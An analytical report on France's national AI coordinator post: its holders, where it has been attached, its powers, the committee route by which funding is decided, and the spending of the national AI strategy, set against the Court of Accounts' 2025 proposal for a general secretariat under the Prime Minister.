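# France's national AI coordinator and the steering of French AI strategy

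## What the coordinator does and who has held the post

France's national coordinator for artificial intelligence (*coordonnateur national pour l'intelligence artificielle*) is the senior official who coordinates the state's AI policy across ministries. The post dates from 2018. The coordinator chairs the committees that prepare spending on AI, advises on regulation and represents French AI policy at home and abroad. The coordinator has a deputy and hardly any other staff.

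That policy is called the national AI strategy, and it has had three phases. The first, from 2018 to 2022, mostly built up research. The government announced the second in November 2021 and carried it out largely between 2023 and 2025, aiming to spread AI through the economy. President Emmanuel Macron announced the third at the AI summit in Paris in February 2025. The state legally committed just under 1.3 billion euros to recipients for the first phase and set aside 1.1 billion for the second. These figures come from *La stratégie nationale pour l’intelligence artificielle* (2025), a report by France's supreme public audit body, the Court of Accounts (Cour des comptes), whose auditors interviewed about fifty people for it.

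### The Villani report and the launch

The strategy grew out of *Donner un sens à l'intelligence artificielle*, a report that the mathematician Cédric Villani delivered in March 2018. Macron announced the strategy the same month, with four aims: to strengthen AI research and higher education, to open up data, to support the economic sectors that AI would affect most, and to give AI an ethical framework. Villani had chosen defence and security, health, the environment and transport as the priority sectors.

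Research soon took precedence over the rest of the strategy, receiving 46 percent of the first phase's commitments. In 2025, the Court of Accounts judged that about a third of Villani's recommendations remained largely unimplemented. The strategy's stated priorities also changed. *Nomination de M. Renaud VEDEL comme Coordinateur national pour l’intelligence artificielle* (2020), a press release from the Prime Minister's office at the Hôtel de Matignon, lists three: talent and investment, the spread of AI, and an ethical model. Open data is no longer among them.

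More than twenty bodies took a direct part in steering or carrying out the first phase, some without clearly defined functions. Inria, the national research institute for computer science, has led the research side since June 2019 and higher education since April 2024. The armed forces ministry ran defence, and the state's digital directorate ran the use of AI in public services. Two public funders, the National Research Agency (ANR) and the investment bank Bpifrance, organised calls for projects and paid the winners. A coordinator in this position works mostly by persuading people who answer to someone else, which limits the coordinator's influence. The armed forces ministry, for example, kept its 366 million euros, more than a quarter of the phase's commitments, under its own management, and the Court of Accounts found that this strand never became a working part of the strategy.

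### Where the office has sat

The first coordinator worked under the Prime Minister, in the interministerial directorate responsible for the state's information systems, which was called DINSIC until October 2019 and has been called DINUM since. The Court of Accounts dates this first period from February 2018 to November 2019. In March 2020 the government moved the office to the Directorate General for Enterprise (DGE), the economy ministry's department for industry and business, because the strategy's industrial side and the spread of AI among companies had become the main concern. The Court found that the office was still there in 2025.

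The office did not begin in the General Secretariat for Investment (SGPI), the Prime Minister's service that runs France 2030, the 54 billion euro investment plan of October 2021 that paid for the strategy's second phase. People sometimes assume it did because the SGPI controls the money and coordinates several related strategies, including those for quantum technologies and cybersecurity, while the DGE coordinates those for AI, cloud computing and 5G. The appointment of the third coordinator, Guillaume Avrin, added to the confusion because the head of the SGPI announced it jointly with two ministers. But the government (2023) attached Avrin to the head of the DGE and had him work only "in liaison with" the SGPI.

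### The holders and the gaps between them

Three people held the post between 2018 and 2025, and a fourth arrived in March 2026.

| Coordinator | In post | Who announced the appointment | Gap before the next arrival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bertrand Pailhès | February or September 2018 to November 2019 | Secretary of state for digital affairs | About 4 months |
| Renaud Vedel | March 2020 to July 2022 | Prime Minister | About 6 months |
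| Guillaume Avrin | January 2023 to June or July 2025 | Research and digital ministers, with the head of the SGPI | About 8 months |
| Name unconfirmed | From March 2026 | Unconfirmed | |

Pailhès, an engineer with degrees from Télécom and Mines, ran the strategy through an interministerial steering committee. It brought together the SGPI, nine ministries, the digital directorate, Inria and the Health Data Hub, the national platform for health data. His starting date is uncertain. The Court gives February 2018, a month before the strategy existed. The engineering school Télécom Paris reported in *Mounir Mahjoubi nomme Bertrand Pailhès* that Mahjoubi, the secretary of state, had appointed him on 25 September 2018. September seems the more likely date of the formal appointment. The auditors may have counted preparatory work, but they do not explain their date.

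Vedel was a senior civil servant who had coordinated AI for the interior ministry. The Prime Minister appointed him to coordinate the strategy across ministries on 9 March 2020. On 13 July 2022 he left to run the office of Jean-Noël Barrot, the new minister delegate for the digital transition. The economy ministry then advertised the post as vacant from 1 October, according to the AI news site ActuIA.

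The government appointed Avrin, a technical specialist, on 26 January 2023. He had engineering degrees from CentraleSupélec and Arts et Métiers and a doctorate in robotics and neuroscience. At the national metrology and testing laboratory, he had headed the work on AI and established methods for evaluating intelligent machines. His mission was worded identically to Vedel's, although the strategy now drew on France 2030 and Avrin had a very different background. According to ActuIA, he held the post until June 2025 and then joined Arlequin AI, a Paris start-up that sells data analysis to governments and companies. A parliamentary question dates his departure to July.

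Antoine Valentin, a member of parliament, put the question to the government in writing in July 2026, under the title *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*. His text is also the source for the claim that a successor arrived in March 2026. It does not name the successor, whose background and mandate remain unconfirmed, as does who held the post in December 2026. The March date is uncertain because Valentin attributes it to the Court of Accounts' report, which was published in November 2025 and cannot have contained it. The vacancy is better supported, since ActuIA reported after Avrin's departure that the ministry was looking for a new coordinator.

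In April 2025 the DGE advertised the deputy's job, which would fall vacant on 25 July, in *Adjoint(e) au coordonnateur national pour l'intelligence artificielle-MICIA-2 H/F* (Direction générale des entreprises, 2025). Unless it found a replacement in time, the two-person office lost both the coordinator and the deputy within weeks of each other. The DGE also warned applicants that the strategy's governance was under review and that the job might change or disappear within six months. In November the Court of Accounts proposed replacing the coordinator with a general secretariat for AI under the Prime Minister.

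The three gaps add up to about a year and a half in the eight years to March 2026. Valentin wrote that nobody steered the strategy during the last of them. That is probably too strong, because the SGPI could still sign investment decisions and there was a minister for AI, Anne Le Hénanff. A National Assembly committee questioned her about her plans on 13 January 2026 (Assemblée nationale, *Audition de Mme Anne Le Hénanff*, 2026). But the strategy lacked the person who chairs its two working committees, and Valentin rightly asked the government which decisions had been delayed as a result.

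### The powers that come with the job

The ministry set out the coordinator's duties in a 2022 job advert for Vedel's successor. According to ActuIA's account of the advert, the coordinator draws up the strategy, oversees its execution and acts as the contact for every state body with an interest in AI. The coordinator also defines the strategy's measures, which its governing committees must then approve. The second phase had 25 measures, and the coordinator was to follow each from design to completion. The coordinator submits funding proposals jointly with the SGPI.

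The coordinator has an advisory role on regulation, giving opinions on draft rules such as the European Union's AI regulation, on parliamentary reports, and on the opinions of the CNIL, the French data protection authority. The coordinator also speaks for France abroad, at the time mainly in the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an international organisation that France was chairing.

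The office had two people, plus interns, to do all this. The Court of Accounts found much the same in 2025, with a coordinator and, for the most part, one deputy. In its advert for the deputy's job, the Direction générale des entreprises expected the deputy to act as secretary to both committees, keep the dashboard of spending and indicators, and help shape training policy with three ministries. The deputy was also to set up a website and social media accounts, prepare replies to Parliament and the auditors, and build up relations with the European Commission. In April 2025 the advert still described a December 2023 summit in India as upcoming. Its figure of 1.5 billion euros for the office's "investment mission" is probably also out of date, because the auditors put the final budget of the second phase at 1,055 million.

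### How a funding decision moves

Suppose that the coordinator wants France 2030 to pay for a new AI programme. The Court of Accounts describes the route it has to take:

1. The project goes through two monthly committees, both with the coordinator in the chair. The steering committee is the wide one. Ministries sit on it alongside the SGPI, DINUM, the national cybersecurity agency and the coordinators of neighbouring strategies, such as those for electronics and digital health. The strategic committee, which dates from October 2021, is narrower: the SGPI, the ministries most concerned, Inria, the ANR and Bpifrance. Its members work out the positions that their administrations will take at the next stage.
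2. The ministerial digital committee (*comité de pilotage ministériel opérationnel du numérique*), which governs the digital side of France 2030, also meets every month and considers the project.
3. Once the project has approval, the SGPI signs a formal investment decision.
4. If the decision exceeds 15 million euros, it also needs the approval of the France 2030 executive committee, made up of the heads of the government departments concerned, and then the agreement of the Prime Minister. This takes several months.
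5. The ANR or Bpifrance runs the call for projects, signs the contracts and pays. The ANR convenes an international jury and sends the Prime Minister a list of proposed winners. Bpifrance works in a similar way but without outside juries.

So the coordinator makes proposals and convenes meetings but has no signing authority. Chairing the two preparatory committees still gives the coordinator a large say in what reaches the digital committee and in what form, but others must agree at every later step.

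The 15 million euro threshold is also low for a national programme. The largest item of the second phase was the AI Clusters, nine university centres for research and training that shared 360 million euros. The average cluster received 40 million, well above the threshold on its own. Of the phase's four priorities, only helping businesses adopt AI had a total budget below the threshold, at 10 million euros. The priority for embedded and trustworthy AI had 221 million. Part of that went to INESIA, the national institute for AI evaluation and security, which the government created in early 2025 as a federation of existing bodies.

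Much of the state's AI funding falls outside the national AI strategy. By the end of 2024, France 2030 had committed 3.4 billion euros to AI across all its strategies. Six months later, commitments under the second phase of the national AI strategy came to 830 million, less than a quarter of that sum. The SGPI leads "Convergence IA", the plan meant to link these funding streams, and the coordinator contributes to it.

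### The minister above the office

No French government had a member with AI in their title until September 2024, when Clara Chappaz became secretary of state for artificial intelligence and digital affairs. The portfolio had previously covered only digital affairs. She worked under the minister for higher education and research, so for about three months she and the AI coordinator belonged to different ministries. This ended in December 2024, when the government made her a minister delegate (a junior minister who works under a full one) and placed her under the economy minister.

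This put the portfolio directly above the coordinator's own department, but the coordinator reports to the director general for enterprise, who serves the ministers. The director general in May 2026 was Thomas Courbe, whose *Maîtriser le numérique pour rester souverains* (Courbe, 2026) named Roland Lescure and Anne Le Hénanff as the ministers committed to France's digital sovereignty. Le Hénanff, who holds the AI portfolio, signed an agreement with the French software industry on 10 September 2026 (numerique.gouv.fr, *Pacte Numérique et IA*). She was still in office on 14 October, when Messéant (2026) asked in *Mais à quoi donc sert un ministre chargé de l'IA* what such a minister is for. The arrival of a minister changed little in the chain of decision below. The SGPI still signs, and the Court of Accounts found the committees largely unchanged from the first phase.

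Other officials and departments now have names that are easily confused with the coordinator's. France has an ambassador for digital affairs and AI, and Adrien Abecassis was appointed to the post on 24 August 2026, on the foreign minister's proposal. Chappaz held it before him, according to Satellifacts' *Adrien Abecassis* (2026). In June 2026 the economy ministry created a Directorate for Artificial Intelligence and Digital Affairs (DIAN), which steers the use of AI inside the economic and finance ministries and the training of their staff. Delpech (2026), in *Création de la « Direction de l’intelligence artificielle et du numérique »*, dismissed it as one more administrative layer. DINUM, where the coordinator was first based, is to become ARIANE, the state's reference authority for AI and digital affairs, according to FW.MEDIA's *De la DINUM à ARIANE* (2026). It handles the government's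 own use of the technology, including the shared models and computing capacity on which ministries run generative AI.

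## The case for a small coordinator inside the economy ministry

The case for leaving the coordinator at the DGE rests on the fact that the strategy mostly funds research, computing power and company projects. The Court of Accounts found that the state used mainly its budget, though it could also have relied on regulation, taxes or partnerships with business. Existing bodies such as the ANR, Bpifrance and Inria can handle that money. On this view, the coordinator's job is to judge where additional money should go, which requires talking constantly to researchers, founders and investors, and a large staff would add little. The coordinator belongs in the economy ministry because AI policy is mainly industrial policy.

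Only the industrial part of this argument explains the office's move to the DGE in 2020. The rest is inferred from how the coordinators worked. During the second phase, the coordinator steered more by consulting senior experts than by following indicators, which could quickly have gone out of date. According to the Court, successive coordinators also did much, with Bpifrance and Inria, to bring laboratories, start-ups, large companies and funders into regular contact. Many of the people involved considered this network one of the strategy's main achievements, although some of them had presumably benefited from it. A small, well-connected office should be good at building such a network.

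Not every coordinator wanted a mainly industrial strategy. In June 2020, three months after the office moved, Renaud Vedel told a conference that he wanted to extend the strategy to education and the ecological transition and to involve local authorities (ActuIA, 2020). The state later cancelled a 77 million euro research programme on digital technology in education, after more than two years of work and a public announcement by the Prime Minister. So the strategy was narrow partly by design and partly because of budget decisions.

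### What the first phase bought

The main investment was in four interdisciplinary AI research centres, known as the 3IA institutes, which an international jury chose in April 2019. They have 150 research chairs: 48 in Paris, 47 on the Côte d'Azur, 31 in Grenoble and 24 in Toulouse. Inria estimates that in four years the network brought together more than 500 researchers, funded nearly 500 doctoral students and postdocs, and trained over 13,000 people a year. But the institutes did not get under way until 2021, and only 8 percent of the chairs are international. The jury gave more weight to the proposed projects than to the strength of the institutions behind them, which may be why it passed over Paris-Saclay, a major French university.

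The second purchase was Jean Zay, a public supercomputer that opened near Paris in 2019. It began with 16 petaflop/s (a petaflop/s is a million billion calculations per second), compared with 200 for Summit in the United States. By June 2022, extensions had raised this to 37. Researchers who publish their work openly use it free of charge, and a team of engineers supports their projects and those of companies. Demand exceeded capacity after every extension. The European Commission later drew on this combination of machine and support staff for its "AI Factories".

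The state also funded two "grand challenges", one on medical diagnosis and the other on making AI systems secure, reliable and certifiable. The second challenge produced Confiance.ai, a software platform for industry with more than a hundred components for trustworthy AI. The second challenge also paid for work by AFNOR, the French standards association, to get more companies into the European and international bodies that write AI standards. But depending on a few individuals is an obvious risk, and both challenges lost momentum when their coordinators left. Nobody then kept proper track of the money or the results.

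These results show that existing institutions could build research capacity with only a very small office to coordinate them. Turning research into products went less well. The DGE evaluated the "AI Challenges", in which start-ups worked on problems set by companies and public bodies, and found that the sponsors adopted the technology in only about one case in ten. More seriously, the French-backed BigScience project produced Bloom, a language model that the Court considered comparable to GPT-3, but no product like ChatGPT followed. According to the Court, this was because nobody had the authority to assemble a consortium of companies and enough money around Bloom. A light coordinator had no obvious way to do this.

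### Where the second-phase money went

The government presented the second phase as an effort to spread AI through the economy. The Court's breakdown of the money set aside looks rather different:

| Priority | Largest items (million euros) | Total (million euros) | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research and higher education | AI Clusters (360), a scheme for training in future skills (200), PEPR IA (73) | 687.9 | 65% |
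| Embedded, frugal and trustworthy AI | Call for embedded AI (66), European microelectronics project (50), evaluation and safety of models (36) | 221.0 | 21% |
| Generative AI | Digital commons (58), Jean Zay extension (40), business uses of generative AI (27) | 136.2 | 13% |
| Adoption by firms | IA Booster | 10.0 | 1% |

The AI Clusters took in all four 3IA institutes and added five other centres. They are supposed to train 101,600 people a year by 2030, up from 39,200 in 2023, and the ANR planned to measure the first results in 2026. Most attracted well over the required 20 percent in private co-funding, which suggests that companies wanted them. But their public money pays mainly for temporary staff, so a university that wants to keep a new course running has to find permanent teachers elsewhere.

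PEPR IA is a research programme of nine projects and more than 50 teams. It has involved 150 researchers, recruited 150 doctoral students and produced about 90 conference papers, two-thirds of them at leading conferences. It covers the mathematical foundations of AI, trustworthy and distributed systems, and AI that runs on little energy or inside devices such as vehicles and robots. The organisers consulted scientists widely when they began designing it in late 2021, but generative AI did not emerge as a priority.

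The work in the second line of the table has had mixed results. AFNOR wrote a reference framework for energy-saving AI, which in late 2025 was on its way to becoming an international standard. Embedded AI, where France hoped to use its strength in transport, remained fragile because French hardware companies struggled to raise money and to stand out from foreign competitors.

The spending split gives no particular reason to prefer the economy ministry, since research and training on this scale would have been just as natural a task for an office under the research minister or the Prime Minister. A defender of the arrangement can reasonably describe the 65 percent as industrial policy too, because companies cannot hire engineers whom nobody has trained. *L'entreprise 5.0* (Michallet and Garnier, 2026), a Senate report on AI and business, quotes the ministry for AI making nearly the same argument,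 that the research spending was indispensable for laying the foundations.

### The turn to generative AI in 2023

The best evidence for a small coordinator comes from 2023. At the start of that year, France had one company working on generative models. The coordinator's office quickly made generative AI a fourth priority, which the 2021 plans had not mentioned. Guillaume Avrin, then new to the post, met the main founders, often before they had created their companies or decided to build them in France. Within months, about ten French companies were active, with products that included text, images, voice and software agents.

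To support the change, the state funded a 58 million euro call for projects to create "digital commons", meaning open resources for generative AI that others could reuse. The Court judged that this helped French companies attract funding and encouraged some of them to develop open models, especially for images. The state spent another 40 million euros to upgrade the Jean Zay supercomputer from 37 to 126 petaflop/s, and kept it running during the work. Even then, demand for the machine was more than five times what it could supply.

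The dates and payments allow a rough test of the claim that the office could redirect money quickly:

| Measure | First announced | First money committed | Programmed (million euros) | Paid by 30 June 2025 (million euros) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jean Zay extension | June 2023 | December 2023 | 40 | 39.6 |
| Digital commons | June 2023 | June 2024 | 58 | 9.0 |
| Engineers supporting Jean Zay users | June 2023 | December 2024 | 10 | 1.3 |
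| Business uses of generative AI | April 2024 | None by June 2025 | 27 | 0 |

The supercomputer took six months and the digital commons took a year, which is fast for this strategy, since the AI Clusters took three years. But the measure closest to ordinary businesses was the slowest, and almost all the money that moved quickly went to the supercomputer, Jean Zay, which already had an operator, a site and a queue of users.

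If the new companies appeared within months of early 2023, money first committed in June 2024 cannot explain why. The coordinator's meetings or the signal that the June 2023 announcements sent to investors might explain it, but so might the quality of French researchers and the worldwide rush of capital into AI after ChatGPT. The Court credits the coordination with reacting well, which seems fair, but there is little evidence about how much difference the reaction made.

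The episode is weaker evidence about the office's location than it first seems. Both large measures exceeded 15 million euros and needed the Prime Minister's agreement, so the speed depended on the centre of government as much as on the DGE. Room in the budget came partly from cuts elsewhere, including 90 million euros from the AI Clusters and 15 million from help for firms adopting AI. The overall budget was also shrinking, so these cuts cannot all be counted as transfers to generative AI.

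### What the AI Commission added

For longer-term advice, the government turned to a temporary AI Commission. Its co-chairs were the economist Philippe Aghion and Anne Bouverot, who chairs the board of the École normale supérieure. They delivered their report to the President in March 2024. Its proposals included a 10 billion euro investment fund for AI and a change to life insurance taxation that would steer some household savings towards innovation.

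The state adopted neither. Instead, it announced in February 2025 that Bpifrance would support the AI sector with the same amount, 10 billion euros, by 2029. This fits the light model well because the state used an existing public bank rather than creating a new fund. The sum is more than nine times the budget of the second phase.

It is less clear whether other advice from the commission was followed. The commission wanted France to look for its own niches in AI chips rather than chase the leading manufacturers, and the third phase includes 25 million euros for new ideas in chips and the software that links applications. The commission also called for a different approach to personal data that would make innovation easier, and the Court was still recommending such changes in November 2025.

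### What the rankings can show

Between September 2024 and September 2025, France rose from 13th to 5th in the Global AI Index, Tortoise Media's ranking of countries. The Court cites the rise as a sign of progress, and Michallet and Garnier repeat it. France has more than 4,000 AI researchers, the third most in the world. The Court counted over 1,000 AI start-ups in 2025, twice as many as in 2021, while the industry association Hub France IA listed 976 in 2026. The two counts probably use different definitions.

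None of this shows what the coordinator caused. A country's rank depends on what other countries do and on how the publisher weights its data, so a jump of eight places in one year need not mean that the country changed much. The timing also weakens the case for a causal link. The state first committed money to the AI Clusters in November 2024, two months after the index put France 13th, and had paid out only €61 million of the €360 million by June 2025. Few of the new courses and research posts could have produced results by September 2025.

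Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy Ranking fits the strategy's timetable better. France rose from fifth in 2021 to third in 2023 on research, training and infrastructure, where public bodies do much of the work. By then the 3IA institutes and Jean Zay were operating. But crediting the strategy with the rise would require an estimate of where France would have stood without it, and the state has not produced one. It launched the second phase without an overall evaluation of the first, and the third without a thorough evaluation of either.

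### The objection about ordinary firms

The main objection to the coordinator's record concerns the thousands of companies that do not make AI but could use it. If AI policy is industrial policy, its results should appear in these companies too. The strategy had only one instrument aimed directly at them, IA Booster, which Bpifrance ran for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) and somewhat larger mid-sized firms.

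IA Booster worked in stages. More than 20,000 people took part in its webinars and online courses, and nearly 1,000 firms completed a self-assessment. About 700 then bought a subsidised diagnosis, in which consultants spent two or three months looking for useful applications and found simple, inexpensive ones every time. About 120 firms went on to a second assignment to choose a solution and plan its introduction. Bpifrance had planned a further stage, in which consultants would help test the solution, but lacked the money for it when the Court examined the scheme. By April 2026, Michallet and Garnier listed this stage among the available services.

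The coordination told the auditors that the scheme had limited impact, could not grow to the necessary size and hardly corrected a real market failure. It preferred to back French AI start-ups, whose products could reach many more companies. Michallet and Garnier put the price of a diagnosis at 13,000 euros, half of it paid by Bpifrance, and the number of French SMEs at 159,000. Subsidising one diagnosis per SME at that rate would cost just over 1 billion euros, about as much as the entire second phase, which supports the point about size. The firms would still have to buy and install AI products.

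The rest of the reply is weaker. The government cut the scheme's budget from 25 million to 10 million euros in 2023, before anyone could tell from the 2024 rollout whether it worked. There is also no good evidence that supporting suppliers did more for ordinary firms. The Court concluded that adoption had not accelerated as hoped. There were cheaper options between individual consulting and waiting for start-ups to sell their products. The DGE tried one in early 2025 by collecting nearly 600 accounts of companies' experience with AI, and it was preparing a public map of applications that already worked.

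By April 2026 the ministry had largely conceded the objection. It told Michallet and Garnier that AI was spreading too slowly through the economy and that direct support for companies should now take priority. But it described this support as helping companies overcome technical obstacles so that they could offer valuable solutions, which still sounds more like aid to suppliers than to businesses that would use AI, such as a bakery or a machine shop.

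### Osez l'IA

The new approach had begun the previous summer. The French government's *Le plan pour diffuser l'IA dans toutes les entreprises* (2025), better known as Osez l'IA ("Dare to use AI"), appeared on 1 July 2025. It set these targets for the share of firms using AI:

| Type of firm | Level given at launch | Target for 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large groups | 53% | 100% |
| SMEs and mid-sized firms | 13% | 80% |
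| Very small firms | 8% | 50% |

The plan included 200 million euros of support, 300 "AI ambassadors" to advise firms around the country, and an online academy. The government wanted 15 million working people to be trained by 2030. The plan also kept the diagnoses from IA Booster and added loan guarantees and a competition for more ambitious projects. This was a much larger effort than the 10 million euros of the second phase, and it came from the same economy ministry, so the coordinator's position there had not prevented a change of direction.

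The 13 percent starting point is less certain than the targets suggest. It comes from a 2024 survey and refers to SMEs using a ready-made AI product. In a Bpifrance survey from June 2025, 32 percent of the heads of SMEs and mid-sized firms said their company was already using AI. Depending on which definition the government chooses, the same firms could be far from the 2030 target or more than a third of the way there.

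The results up to April 2026 were modest. According to Michallet and Garnier, 1,200 firms had received a diagnosis since 2024, and another 2,000 were due to get one in 2026 and 2027. Together, these firms would make up about 2 percent of the country's SMEs. AI use among small and very small firms nearly doubled between 2024 and 2025, but the plan existed for only half of 2025, so much of the growth must have had other causes. Thirty-two percent of these firms did not intend to use AI in the near future.

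The coordinator's post was empty for most of this time, and Michallet and Garnier confirm that the successor arrived only in March 2026. The number of diagnoses still rose from about 700 to 1,200 between the Court's investigation and their report, so Bpifrance could evidently keep an existing scheme going by itself.

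## The case for a secretariat under the Prime Minister

Bpifrance could not, however, decide which ministry should do what, or whose budget should pay for it. Those decisions require influence across the whole government, and in November 2025 the Court of Accounts concluded that a tiny office inside the economy ministry had too little. AI had mainly concerned specialists in 2018, but by 2025 it affected most areas of public policy. The Court argued that the state could no longer manage AI policy as one France 2030 programme among others, or even as one part of its digital policy.

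Parliament's recent work supports the claim that AI affects many areas of policy. Michallet and Garnier list Senate reports since 2024 on AI in health, taxes and benefits, education, the environment, local services, the legal professions and the arts. OPECST's *Examen du rapport « ChatGPT, et après ? »* (2024), the minutes of a meeting of Parliament's science and technology office, covers subjects including disinformation, cybersecurity, energy use and jobs. But a technology can matter to every ministry without needing a central office. The case for a secretariat depends on whether weak steering did any damage and whether a stronger office would have prevented it.

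### The proposal

The Court proposed replacing the coordinator's post with a general secretariat for AI, attached directly to the Prime Minister. The secretariat would be responsible for all AI policy, including things AI depends on, such as chips, electricity and data, and for a single budget covering the ministries involved. It would have authority over the bodies that carry out the policy and would run a network of AI coordinators in the ministries. It would also have a proper team with a range of skills, which the government would staff by redeployment, so no new posts would be needed.

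Existing bodies would keep most of the practical work. Inria would lead on research and training, the DGE on business, and DINUM and the directorate for public transformation on the civil service. The Court also wanted the state to manage more projects directly and rely less on scattered calls for projects. The ANR would gradually concentrate on open calls in which researchers choose their own subjects. The new national council on AI and digital affairs, an advisory body, would work alongside the secretariat, with separate groups for users, developers, evaluators and people who study AI's effects on society.

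The Court does not explain how this "authority" would work, and a lot depends on it. The DGE answers to the economy minister, and universities largely run their own affairs. A secretary-general presumably could not overrule a minister and could only ask the Prime Minister to settle the dispute, though that would still be more than the coordinator could do. The deadline was also very tight, since the Court published its report in November and wanted the secretariat in place by the end of the year.

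### What became of the money

The first phase came fairly close to its planned total, but the money did not go where the government had said it would:

| First phase, 2018 to 2022 | Programmed (million euros) | Committed (million euros) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research | 445 | 588 |
| Defence and security | 410 | 366 |
| Public services and data | 154 | 204 |
| Economy | 390 | 114 |
| Higher education, excluding doctorates | 128 | 0 |
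| Total | 1,527 | 1,272 |

Support for the economy received less than a third of the planned amount, and higher education got nothing. These figures are approximate because the money came from several ministries' budgets and a collection of older investment funds, and nobody kept a full account of it. When the auditors asked for one, the departments in charge had great difficulty producing it. The Court could not establish a reliable figure for private contributions.

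For the second phase, the government announced 2.1 billion euros in November 2021, including 1.5 billion from the state. The state eventually programmed 1,055 million. By 30 June 2025 it had committed 830 million and paid 289 million. The Court divides payments by commitments to get a spending rate of 35 percent. The state had paid about 27 percent of the sum programmed and about 19 percent of the 1.5 billion it had announced. The Jean Zay extension and a European microelectronics project account for 90 million of the 289 million paid. Without them, the Court's spending rate would fall to little more than a quarter.

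Between the two phases, annual commitments rose slightly, from about 250 million euros to 280 million. Planned amounts rose much faster, from 310 million a year to 520 million. The state therefore fell further behind its own announcements, even though it did not spend less on AI than before.

Michallet and Garnier put the cost of the strategy at 2.4 billion euros. This is probably the sum of rounded totals for its two phases, 1.3 billion committed in the first and 1.1 billion programmed in the second. By mid-2025 the state had committed about 2.1 billion.

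### The AI Clusters, from announcement to payment

The state pays research grants in instalments over several years, so a low payment rate is not necessarily a sign of failure. But the government took three years to commit any money to the AI Clusters. It announced them in November 2021, with 450 million euros over seven years. Universities submitted their bids around the end of 2022. The government then cut the programme to 360 million over five years, and first committed money in November 2024. By the end of June 2025, it had paid 61 million.

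That last figure is 17 percent of the total, about what one would expect the state to pay in the first seven or eight months of a five-year programme. Almost all the delay therefore came before the state committed the money.

The cut mainly shortened the universities' funding period, while average funding per year rose from about 64 million euros to 72 million. The Court had already criticised the four-year funding of the 3IA institutes in its 2023 report on the strategy's research side, pointing out that similar German centres could plan further ahead. Temporary funding kept the 3IA institutes going while they waited for the new programme.

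The Court gives several reasons for the delay, none of which was mainly the coordinator's doing. France 2030's procedures were complex, and officials waited for politicians to confirm decisions at annual events such as VivaTech, the Paris technology fair. The state also wanted to assess the projects carefully, so applicants and the officials examining their bids went through several rounds of revision. Budget renegotiations then disrupted the selection.

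### Where the coordinator's influence ended

Coordination often worked within France 2030. The coordinator's office designed the call for embedded AI projects together with the national electronics strategy. It also worked with the cloud strategy to fund the Jean Zay extension and Alice Recoque, a much larger supercomputer due for completion by the end of 2026. But the DGE ran the electronics and cloud strategies too, so these successes mostly involved colleagues in the same department. Coordination worked less well when the coordinator needed other parts of the state.

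The clearest case is the Health Data Hub, which the state created in July 2019 to bring together health data on everyone treated in France for research, including research that uses AI. The platform opened early, in April 2020, because of the pandemic, and stored its data on the cloud servers of a large American company. In October 2020 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, noted that the data could not legally leave the European Union, but found that nobody could completely rule out a request for access from American intelligence services. The government promised to move the platform to a European host within two years, and missed the deadline. In January 2022 it dropped its request to the CNIL, the data protection authority, for the platform to hold a copy of the main national health database, because it expected a refusal.

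The coordinator's office tried to help, and the DGE studied what French cloud companies could offer. But according to the Court, the discussion was limited to who should host the data. Nobody compared the medical and economic benefits of using the data with the actual risk. Meanwhile, researchers needed approval for each project, which could take more than six months. In December 2023, a government-commissioned review led by Jérôme Marchand-Arvier recommended deciding on hosting before anything else. The government announced a tender for a sovereign host in July 2025, with the service due to start in summer 2026.

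In the civil service, the problem was a lack of money. During the first phase, the state put about 80 million euros into a call for projects to modernise public services. The call supported 46 AI projects, including tools to reduce errors in traffic fines, remove names from court rulings and detect fake online reviews. Lab IA, a support team for government departments, helped with 25 more experiments. The Court found the projects interesting but isolated, and several Lab IA products did well in trials but struggled to reach national use. From 2023, the strategy provided no money for AI in public administration. France 2030's rules did not cover it, and the government did not make it a priority in any other budget.

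DINUM carried on with inexpensive shared tools under the name Albert. The first was an assistant for staff at France Services, the local offices where people get help with official procedures. Its 2023 trial exposed serious problems with the quality of its answers and with tracing their sources. Albert API, which gives departments access to open-source models, has done better, and more than 200 public digital products use it. But it receives only 10,000 requests a day, or about 50 per product, and there is little objective evidence of its effects.

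Education had a similar problem. In 2023 the Court asked the state to work out how many teachers and researchers with AI training it would need, and to plan accordingly, but by 2025 the state had not done so. In July 2025 a review of AI in university teaching estimated that its proposals would cost 300 to 500 million euros over the first five years, but there was no budget for them.

### Which faults a secretariat would cure

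A secretariat would probably do little to reduce the delays. The SGPI and the larger investment decisions already come under the Prime Minister. A secretary-general with direct access might get the Prime Minister's agreement sooner, but the steps would remain unless the government also simplified them, which it could do without creating a secretariat. The Court also recommends shorter deadlines and more flexible France 2030 rules. An office closer to the Prime Minister might be even more prone to delaying announcements until VivaTech.

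A single AI budget would make cuts easier to see, and perhaps easier to resist, but it would also give a finance minister one obvious place to look for savings. A secretariat also would not solve the AI Clusters' dependence on temporary staff.

Officials have also fixed some weaknesses under the existing system. The 2023 report found that they had gradually stopped tracking the strategy's indicators. In 2024 they adopted four new ones, but they update them only once a year, which limits their use for day-to-day decisions. The move to France 2030 made the budget easier to follow, and the SGPI now sends Parliament quarterly financial reports. Of the seven recommendations from 2023, the Court considers four implemented, two partly implemented and one, on planning for trained teachers and researchers, not implemented. One of the partly implemented recommendations concerns the budget document,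 which covers the strategy but not all public spending on AI.

The argument is much stronger for problems that involve several ministries. France 2030 could not pay for AI in the civil service, so a coordinator who depended on France 2030 had no money to offer for it. A secretariat with its own budget could have funded this work if the government had given it enough money. It could also have pushed for an earlier decision on the Health Data Hub, where someone had to choose between the legitimate interests of health, industry and data protection officials.

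Even there, the Prime Minister's authority would not have guaranteed a solution. The state created the hub while the first coordinator was still working under the Prime Minister, and successive Prime Ministers could have settled the hosting question at any time. A secretariat could not have overruled the Conseil d'État or the CNIL either. It would mainly have made the problem harder for the government to ignore, which is useful but less than "authority" implies.

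### What followed the proposal

The Court must send its drafts to the ministers concerned and publish their replies as an annex, but its report lists only two annexes, a glossary and a table on the 2023 recommendations. It is unconfirmed whether the government formally accepted or rejected the secretariat, or whether it had created one by December 2026.

The government appears to have kept the existing model, at least at first. The coordinator's post was vacant when the report came out, but the government filled it in March 2026 rather than let it lapse. In the 2025-26 parliamentary session, a minister giving evidence to an inquiry by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, still counted the AI strategy among the state's "ambitious sectoral strategies", alongside the one for cloud computing. This sectoral approach is close to the one the Court wanted to abandon.

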